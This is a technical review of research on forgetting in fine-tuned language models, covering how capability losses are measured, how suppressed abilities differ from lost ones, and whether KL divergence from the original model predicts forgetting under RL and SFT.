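In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or bar exam questions with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and measured nine other abilities. Most of the losses in these abilities were strongly correlated. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, led to the same choice of learning rate and batch size as all nine.

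The two results are compatible. Joshi and colleagues mainly varied how aggressively they trained, and too high a learning rate damages many abilities at once. Thede and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed and varied the model and the data. So a few tests may be enough for choosing a learning rate, but they can still miss a loss in one area. For example, none of the nine abilities involved other languages.

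### When a change counts as a loss

The average of −12.66% includes verbosity and formatting, so the loss would be smaller for a team that wants terse, plain answers. But shorter answers can still leave out something important. CapTrack checks this by splitting a reference answer into separate claims and counting how many appear in the model's answer. The families whose answers shrank most also left out the most claims, which suggests that some of the shortening removed important content.

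The drop in coverage may mean that the models lost the habit of answering completely rather than the knowledge to do so, since they were not asked for complete answers in the test. Running DPO after instruction fine-tuning moved the Llama models' coverage from −14.1% to +4.8%, though Thede and colleagues caution that such a recovery could come partly from padding.

Refusal is harder to interpret, because a higher refusal rate can be good or bad. CapTrack counts fewer refusals of harmful requests as forgetting, and it found a drift of −7.1% in the Llama models after DPO. Training on harmless data can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusal weakened in 22 of 40 LoRA runs. In those runs, most of the change in one measure of the models' internal activity came within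 the first 200 training examples.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests, so CapTrack also counts refusals of ordinary mathematics problems.

The test of underspecified requests is more ambiguous. Thede and colleagues took prompts in which a question follows a long text and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. They describe a good model as one that detects that something is missing and responds appropriately, without inventing an answer or refusing. But they define the score as how often the model attempts the task instead of refusing. A reply that it cannot see a question would fit their description of good behaviour, but a judge might class it as a refusal. The 54.9% drop in the Gemma models could therefore include some improvement, and somebody would have to read the answers to find out.

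### Why estimates of forgetting differ

Tang and colleagues report much larger losses than most other studies. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialise in mathematics and eight in programming, all of them popular downloads, and the other three are the nutrition models that Tang and colleagues trained themselves. Their general scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average:

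| Models | Test | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Format rules in mathematics problems | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | Word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Programming | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Programming | Exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Programming | SQuAD2.0 (reading, English) | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Programming | FQuAD2.0 (reading, French) | 81.0 | 66.2 |
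| Programming | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Programming | ACPBench (planning) | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Reply in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognise input that is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The two nutrition scores raise the average loss considerably; without them, it is 23.7 points. The third row comes from MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, but the score does not depend on whether the mathematics is right. Seven of the eleven scores depend on whether the model follows an instruction about the form or language of its reply, or about how to treat unsuitable input. Those seven scores fell by an average of 40.2 points, compared with 20.8 points for the four tests of reading and planning.

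Harmon and colleagues found only low to moderate forgetting, partly because their 12 benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning. OpenThinker3 lost 8.4% of the answers in their survey. Tang and colleagues tested eight mathematics models, including two sizes of OpenThinker3, and found an average loss of 18.6 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

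Joshi and colleagues saw the same contrast in their training runs. Most of the loss was on tests where the model has to write something, such as IFEval, programming, mathematics and safety, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable. The average loss can therefore depend on the mix of tests. Suppose that training lowers every written test by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged. The average would fall by about 11 points across the nine abilities that Joshi and colleagues tested, five of which are written, but by only 4 points across the five benchmarks in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one of which is written.

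Prompts and scoring programs can also hide losses or make them appear where there are none. Harmon and colleagues normally gave base models worked examples. Without them, a specialised programming model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. A scoring program that missed the answer would wrongly count the knowledge as lost. The examples reduced this problem, but they also helped the model follow the kind of instructions that IFEval tests. CapTrack assesses correctness and format separately. If a multiple-choice answer has the wrong format, a judge decides whether it is correct, and other tests measure the format.

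The training data also differs. Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition models for ten epochs on a single prompt template, whereas Harmon and colleagues studied widely used pipelines, many with more varied data. Narrow data probably explains some of the damage, but the subject matter alone doesn't account for it. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general instructions, some abilities suffered less and others more. Researchers can also disagree about how broad a dataset is. Tang and colleagues class OpenThinker3 as a mathematics model, while Harmon and colleagues cite it as an example of broad training.

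How strongly a model is trained affects how much it forgets, even when the data is the same. In one comparison by Joshi and colleagues, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size lowered the score on the new tool-use task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the older abilities. Researchers who choose training settings only by performance on the new task may therefore report more forgetting than necessary.

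Finally, the labels mean different things. CapTrack would call a fall from 80% to 70% major, but it would be moderate on Harmon and colleagues' scale.

The studies suggest that common training pipelines preserve most of the knowledge measured by multiple-choice tests. The abilities to follow instructions and reply in the right language are lost more easily, particularly after long training on one kind of task.

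### Abilities that no protective method was tuned on

A method that prevents forgetting on its chosen targets may protect little else. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the Chinese stance task from TRACE and tried adding practice on older tasks. They then tested four other tasks, whose examples, descriptions and scores had played no part in choosing or writing the practice material:

| Training | Mean change in accuracy on the four held-out tasks |
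|---|---|
| New task only | −4.34 points |
| With practice on one older task | −3.99 points |
| With practice on four older tasks, real examples | +0.86 points |
| With practice on four older tasks, generated examples | +1.07 points |

Accuracy on the new task rose by about 27.8 points in every case, so the better results did not come from learning the new task less well. Practice on one older task barely helped on other tasks, and a team that tested only that older task would have missed this.

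But the held-out tasks were fairly similar to the practice tasks. One, SVAMP, consists of simple arithmetic word problems, much like the GSM8K problems used for practice. Another, ARC-Challenge, contains school science questions that resemble parts of MMLU. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether practice would also protect refusals or long conversations.

Joshi and colleagues split most of their benchmarks in two, chose the training settings on one part and reported results on the other. With these settings, SFT on chemistry raised chemistry accuracy by 34.6 points and lowered the average score on nine older abilities by only 1.4. The split guards against settings that happen to suit particular questions. But the researchers used the same nine abilities to choose the settings, so losses in other abilities could be larger.

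The choice of held-out abilities also depends on the new task, because a test that is uninformative after training on one task may be useful after training on another. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with identical settings on medical questions and on the stance task. Accuracy on SVAMP rose by about six points after the medical training but by only about one after the stance training.

Held-out tests also lose their value if a team keeps using them to make decisions. For example, if the team changes the training mixture because of a poor multilingual score, the multilingual test becomes part of the tuning, and the final check needs to test an ability that has not influenced any decision.

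## Telling lost abilities from suppressed ones

When a fine-tuned model fails a test that the original model passed, it may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. The nutrition model that estimated the carbohydrate in "Hello, world!" might still tell a meal from a greeting if asked directly. An ability is suppressed if the model no longer uses it by default but can regain it through something that doesn't teach the ability. It is lost if the model would have to learn it again.

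Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed an explanation of suppression in 2023. A prompt rarely states its exact task, so the model has to infer it, and fine-tuning skews that inference towards the tasks in the training data. They tested this by translating prompts into other languages. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, the translated prompts looked less like it but still required the same ability. This recovered some of the reasoning ability that had seemed to disappear after training on code.

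In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in small synthetic experiments that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal change on top of them, which the paper calls a wrapper. A few steps of training on a relevant task revived the old ability.

### Six tests for a suppressed ability

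The table below lists the tests from weakest to strongest. Stronger tests can find abilities that weaker ones miss, but they are also more likely to supply the ability themselves or to detect information that the model can't use.

| Test | If the ability appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The old prompt failed to bring it out | Very little, since another prompt might work |
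| Worked examples in the prompt | The model still has it, unless the examples gave away the method | The problem is probably more than the answer format |
| Many samples per question | The model can still produce the answer, if guessing would rarely succeed | The answer has become very rare or is gone |
| Starting the answer in the old style | The model can continue a good solution but rarely begins one, unless the opening contained the key step | The damage goes beyond how answers begin |
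| Brief retraining on unrelated data | The ability survived in the weights | The ability is lost, or the suppression is too strong for so little training |
| Probes of internal activations | The information is present, though the model may not use it | The information is gone, or the probe cannot read its new form |

Even a prompt can contribute so much to a correct answer that the answer is weak evidence the model kept the ability. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained open-weight models on a series of tasks. For each task they picked 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before it forgot the task and incorrectly afterwards. They then used a search algorithm to look for a meaningless string of tokens that, when added to the question, made the model give the right answer or begin a correct explanation.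 The strings restored more than 90% of the answers.

However, one of the tasks, MNLI, has only three possible answers, and a search over many strings may push a model towards any of them. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk in some runs by searching only for the first 20% of an explanation, which they found did not reveal the answer. A stricter check would be to run the same search for a wrong answer, or on a model that had never learned the task.

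Worked examples are most useful when the answer format may be the problem, as it was for the specialised programming models in the survey by Harmon and colleagues. But examples can bias the answers, for instance in a test of truthfulness, so the researchers suggest trying examples that show only the format.

Format problems can also vary from one training run to the next. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and repeated one run with three random seeds. Accuracy was about 76% in two runs and 68.7% in the third. In the weaker run, 41% of answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 3% and 10% in the other two. Reinforcement learning later cut the share of such answers in one released model from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards made no difference.

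Repeated sampling works only when a lucky guess is unlikely. On a question with four options, random guessing would almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. On open-ended questions, the test can still miss an ability that the model rarely uses. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the chance of solving a problem from 20% to 1%. The original model would almost always solve it at least once in 64 attempts, but for the fine-tuned model the chance is

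$$1-(1-0.01)^{64} \approx 47\%$$

Even 1,000 attempts may be too few to reveal what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open-weight assistants. It also trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every incorrect one. The study did not fine-tune the assistants further, so the result concerns the limits of sampling, not forgetting.

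Starting the answer for the model raises the same problem as a very helpful prompt. When Sun and colleagues supplied the beginning of a correct explanation, Llama 2 13B regained its earlier performance with the first 30% of the explanation on one task and the first 40% on MNLI. The much smaller Qwen2 0.5B needed 80%. Only the first 20% contained no information about the answer, and it produced only partial recovery. The longer openings may have given the models part of the solution.

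A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Its score means little without a baseline, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The probes scored 71–83% on facts that the models had seen in training, but still scored 51–64% on questions about later events. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found a similar effect in image classifiers. When a model was trained from scratch without one class of images, a probe still recognised 45% of that class, compared with 98% in the original model.

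A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) took Pythia-70M, a small language model, and removed from one layer the direction that a probe used to detect memorised text. The signal at that layer fell by three quarters, but the model still recited the text. Loss and suppression can also occur together. In the image models of *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), correcting for a shift in the activations restored most of the accuracy on an earlier task, but some accuracy stayed lost with all but one of the training methods.

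### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues coined the term "spurious forgetting" for sudden drops in performance that are easy to reverse. They pretrained a model on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, such as birthday and employer, and taught it to answer questions about those facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

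Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help work out another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% in copies taken during the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% in copies taken at the end. The model had kept almost all the facts but no longer produced them when asked.

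In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues identified a mechanism that can produce such a drop. They pretrained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on facts about two groups of invented people, with a different set of possible answers for each group. Then they trained it on facts about new people, whose answers all came from the second group's set. The model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and later declined slowly.

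Questions of the same kind have similar representations inside the model, so early training updates shift them all in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the new answers now receive higher scores. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift becomes a hindrance, and training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, changes specific to single facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

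To check this, Palit and colleagues split the change in the logits for each old fact $a$ after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all old facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the remainder for that fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random claims about invented people, but it never recovered during training when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the shared push stayed useful for the product facts because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer.

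But the model still stored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues subtracted the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and this restored recall of most of them in both cases. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. Once the model had learned some of the new facts, though, the edit did more than undo part of the training, because the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

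### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long a suppressed ability survives if training continues. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew every rule the model had learned. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each of the 24 symbols had six possible replacement pairs at every level. These pairs work like synonyms, since all six stand for the same symbol.

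After a small transformer had learned the grammar's six rules for each symbol, Luo and colleagues removed three of them from the grammar and continued training the model on sequences that used only the other three. The model only had to stop using half of the rules it had learned.

Luo and colleagues' generation probe samples sequences from the model and counts how often they use rules deleted from the training data. At the start, half of the rules in use were deleted ones, and the share soon fell to nearly zero. Rules at the bottom level, which produce the visible tokens, disappeared first. The time rules took to disappear grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level. With three rules kept, the top level should take about $3^{3/2} \approx 5.2$ times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute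 the slower loss at higher levels to a weaker training signal there, though their derivation is justified only for the bottom level.

The representation probe tests whether the model still treats a deleted rule as a synonym. It takes a sequence $x$, replaces one permitted expansion with a deleted one to produce $Rx$, and compares the model's activations:

$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right]$$

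Here $\hat h$ is a list of $d$ standardised activations, and a value near 1 means that the rest of the network receives almost the same input from both versions. The value stayed near 1 after the deleted rules had disappeared from the model's output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also predict how a sequence containing deleted rules would continue.

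When Luo and colleagues prompted the model with the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it completed the sequence almost entirely with permitted rules. A team that relied on this test alone would have concluded too early that the model had lost the deleted rules.

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that makes each update roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction varies at random, many of the moves cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

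$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates. The time to suppression followed the formula for steady movement, and the time to the loss of representations followed the formula for random movement, so tripling the learning rate made suppression three times faster and the loss nine times faster. This suggests that a lower learning rate gives a team more room to teach a new behaviour before the old one is permanently lost.

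A further experiment supports the role of randomness. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but its representations deteriorated as fast as before.

Luo and colleagues repeated the study with real text, using a model with 34 million weights. They pretrained it on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then continued with English only. The model nearly stopped writing French well before step 100. To check whether it could still process French, they compared its activations for normal French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became much more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing the ability to represent the meaning of a French sentence. The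 results were similar when training continued with French instead of English, and when the two languages were English and Turkish.

A hundred steps is a short run. Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition model for 1,570 steps, although it was over 200 times as large and its learning rate was one sixth as high. Luo and colleagues found the same separation only in some cases when they trained two Qwen programming models to use a single code format, so it is unclear when lasting loss would begin in a large model.

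### Training on another model's answers

Experiments posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 applied several of these tests to larger models. The researchers used LoRA to train "student" models on a "teacher" model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat prompts. They gave each student 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly stayed steady, but some students became much worse at mathematics, particularly on harder problems. The size of the loss varied greatly between student-teacher pairs.

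Qwen students got worse even when they learned from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so imitating a less capable teacher can't be the whole explanation.

The damage may instead have come from too many unlikely tokens in the teacher's answers. However, the students' perplexity on these answers was only weakly related to the damage, and lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than its chat answers despite having higher perplexity. This counts against perplexity as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the explanation from Diao and colleagues, who blame tokens that contradict a model's confident predictions. Numbers in an arbitrary list are hard to predict, so a model's perplexity on them can be high because it is uncertain, not because it is confidently wrong.

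To check whether training had just added noise to the weights, the researchers also trained students on a mixture of answers in the student's own style and in the teacher's, with a different label for each. The students got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's label, whereas random damage to the weights should have made them worse under both labels.

They tentatively conclude that training pushes the student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly. Mathematics would suffer most because it needs many steps of working, while MMLU asks for a single token. Several results fit this explanation:

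- Training on a fairly small number of the student's own earlier answers to general chat prompts usually restored most of its performance.
- Starting a Qwen student's solution with text from the original Qwen helped it much more quickly than the same text helped Llama models. The opening therefore did more than give away part of the solution.
- Qwen3 models that trained with their reasoning mode switched off lost less when the researchers switched it back on for the test.

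In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues report that training on a teacher's solutions lowered the student's performance on a programming benchmark by 3.25%. When the teacher and student took turns writing the solutions, so that the text stayed close to the student's style, performance rose by 11.25%.

The LessWrong researchers, however, count the steps and checks that a model uses as part of its "style", along with its phrasing. A student that has learned to leave out its checks has a different problem from one that has stopped using LaTeX. Comparing solutions with the same length and the same checks would help to separate the two.

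Some of the damage was also harder to reverse. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen students recovered fully after training on their own earlier answers, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. Llama's mathematical performance also fell under both labels. On olympiad problems, a Qwen student with 30 billion weights came closer to the original model's performance as the number of attempts rose to 64, but a gap remained. This gap could mean that good solutions had become rare or that some of the ability had been lost. Reinforcement learning did not consistently close it either.

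### Recovery or relearning

If an ability returns after retraining, the model may have learned it again. Zheng and colleagues ruled this out for separate facts by retraining the model on half of them and testing it on the other half. That method doesn't work for a skill such as multiplication, because practising some problems helps with others.

In the LessWrong experiments, the retraining prompts were unrelated to the mathematics benchmarks, so the students are unlikely to have relearned much mathematics from them. But the answers came from a copy of the student that was still good at mathematics, and those answers could have taught general habits of careful work. To tell whether the retraining recovered the ability or taught it anew, the researchers would need to give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability.

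Luo and colleagues ran this control for French. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model regained its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had seen only English. The model therefore recovered its French in the early case rather than learning it again, but longer English training removed most of the advantage of having known French.

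Slow recovery alone is weaker evidence of loss. In the artificial grammar, the longer the model had trained without the deleted rules, the longer it took to restore them, even while probes could still decode them almost perfectly. Restoring bottom-level rules always took longer than teaching them to a new model, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

Pretraining a large model without mathematics to obtain such a control would be expensive. A team could instead teach an invented cipher to only one of two copies of a model, then give both the same damaging fine-tuning and the same retraining. If only the first copy can use the cipher afterwards, the ability was suppressed. If both copies learn it equally fast, the retraining taught it.

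## Distance from the original model as a predictor of forgetting

Every test described so far needs questions about the abilities a team wants to keep. Another approach is to measure how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's, usually as a KL divergence. This doesn't require correct answers. If this distance reliably predicted forgetting, a team could also use it to detect damage to abilities they hadn't thought to test.

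### Estimating the distance from samples

Nobody can sum the KL formula over every possible answer, because there are far too many. But a KL divergence is an average, so a team can estimate it from samples. For KL(old‖new), it samples answers from the original model and compares their log-probabilities under both models:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P_{\text{old}}(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}) - \log P_{\text{new}}(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})\right]$$

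Suppose the original model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The answer's log-probability is then lower under the fine-tuned model by ln 2 + 0 + ln 1.5, or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Estimating KL(new‖old) instead uses answers sampled from the fine-tuned model and subtracts the original model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's.

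An estimate of the divergence from a single answer can be negative even though the true divergence cannot, so estimates from small samples are noisy. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, reduce this noise by calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

Sampling can still miss rare behaviour. If the original model does something in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example. A behaviour that the fine-tuned model has dropped is even less likely to appear in that model's answers, so KL(old‖new), which is estimated from the original model's answers, is better for finding losses than KL(new‖old).

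A team must also decide whether to report the total per answer or the average per token. The total tends to grow with answer length, which makes it hard to compare across tasks.

### Choosing the prompts

The most direct way to measure distance from the original model is on prompts from the old tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures KL(old‖new) this way. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the original model already matches the correct distribution of answers on an old task, the increase in loss on that task after fine-tuning equals KL(old‖new) on the task's data.

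The link to accuracy is looser. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

$$\text{change in average reward} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward (1 if answers are simply right or wrong), $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D$ is the average KL(old‖new) per token on the original model's own answers. With $\bar D = 0.001$ and answers of up to 100 tokens, accuracy can fall by at most 22 points. With 1,000 tokens, the limit is 71 points, which is hardly reassuring.

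Measuring distance on old-task prompts also requires a list of old tasks, which the team lacks. The team has prompts for the new task, but it wants the model's behavior to change on those. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that distance on the new task is a good substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar.

The team can compare the original and fine-tuned models' next-token predictions at every position in general text, such as encyclopedia articles, without sampling any answers. Such text covers many subjects, but the comparison may miss changes in how the fine-tuned model replies to requests.

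### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, KL(old‖new), measured on new-task prompts, predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the model succeeded, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

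One study trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and retaining older ones. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on older ones. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses, most clearly in mathematics. Repeating SFT on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights gave much the same trade-off.

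To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained a three-layer network on both this task and FashionMNIST, a clothing-recognition task. Then they fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

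One version of SFT always used 0 for even digits and 1 for odd digits. Another chose randomly between 0 and 4, or between 1 and 5. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(old‖new) on the digits, the results for all methods fell on a single curve. They also tried other measures of change, and fitted a quadratic curve to each. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

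| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

For the language models, the fit with KL(old‖new) was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed training labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's output probabilities. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is stronger evidence than the curve, because they changed the distance deliberately and forgetting changed with it. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network also matched RL, so the choice of answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

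However, the network had already learned the digit task from random labels of the right parity, so training on the constructed labels came close to repeating its original training. A language model learning an unfamiliar task has no such labels.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Suppose the original model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.02, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the model's preference between A and B, A ends at about 0.94 and B at 0.06. The distance is

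$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.30+0.02} \approx 1.14 \text{ nats}$$

If a human expert happened to write B and the model learns to give only that answer, the distance is ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original.

RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and this model produces A fifteen times as often as B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever always-correct model has the smallest KL(new‖old). The proof assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted answers almost exactly and that the possible models form a mathematically convenient family, which neural networks generally don't.

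Ordinary gradient steps can give a slightly different result. If each answer has its own logit, the expected RL update raises A's logit fifteen times as fast as B's, so A becomes increasingly likely relative to B. Even if the model ends up giving only A, the distance is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats, still far below 3.91.

The theorem minimises KL(new‖old), but the measure that best predicted forgetting was KL(old‖new). That direction is infinite for any always-correct model in this example, because the original sometimes gave wrong answers. To compare the two directions, suppose that both fine-tuned models still give wrong answers 5% of the time, in the same proportions as before:

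| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its preference | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| Imitates B | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 2.72 | 3.45 |

KL divergence is lower in both directions for the model that keeps its preference. But even that model has a KL(old‖new) of 1.43 nats, all from becoming more accurate. For the model that imitates B, the change from A to B adds another 1.29 nats. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that separates the part due to accuracy from the parts due to changes among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. A team that measures only the total KL on new-task prompts cannot tell how much of it comes from the intended improvement.

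A and B might differ only in style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear classifier, fitting the style of correct examples can shift the boundary between classes and cause errors on examples that were previously classified correctly. In the idealised version of the model, RL avoids this because it does not favour one style over another.

RL also differs from SFT in that it can penalize wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting, including the one that trained only on the model's correct answers. The off-policy method that penalized wrong answers behaved much like SFT.

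### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data, but found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They measured losses on the tasks they had not trained on, together with a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. For SFT, the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers kept only correct ones. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

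| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

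A negative loss is an improvement. On IFEval, SFT both learned and forgot more than GRPO, so part of the difference in forgetting may come from the difference in learning. On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and forgot nothing on average.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which one protected the old abilities. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers learned less but forgot little. SFT on answers the model generated at the start of each epoch matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild forgetting or none. The researchers conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less, and that the data need not be perfectly up to date.

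A simulation illustrates the idea with bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model consisted of a single curve, simulated RL lost more of the old behaviour than simulated SFT. When the model had a separate curve for each behaviour, RL could move the new curve and leave the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old one. RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

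To test the claim from *RL's Razor*, Chen and colleagues estimated KL(old‖new) from 100 evaluation examples per run. The estimate's correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.27.

The pooled correlation somewhat understates how well KL predicts forgetting, largely because it puts different tasks on one scale. Distances on Countdown ranged from 35 to 1,255, while those on the other two tasks never exceeded 62. Across the 18 runs that Chen and colleagues list for the two smaller models, the pooled correlation is again 0.52, but the correlation within each task is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

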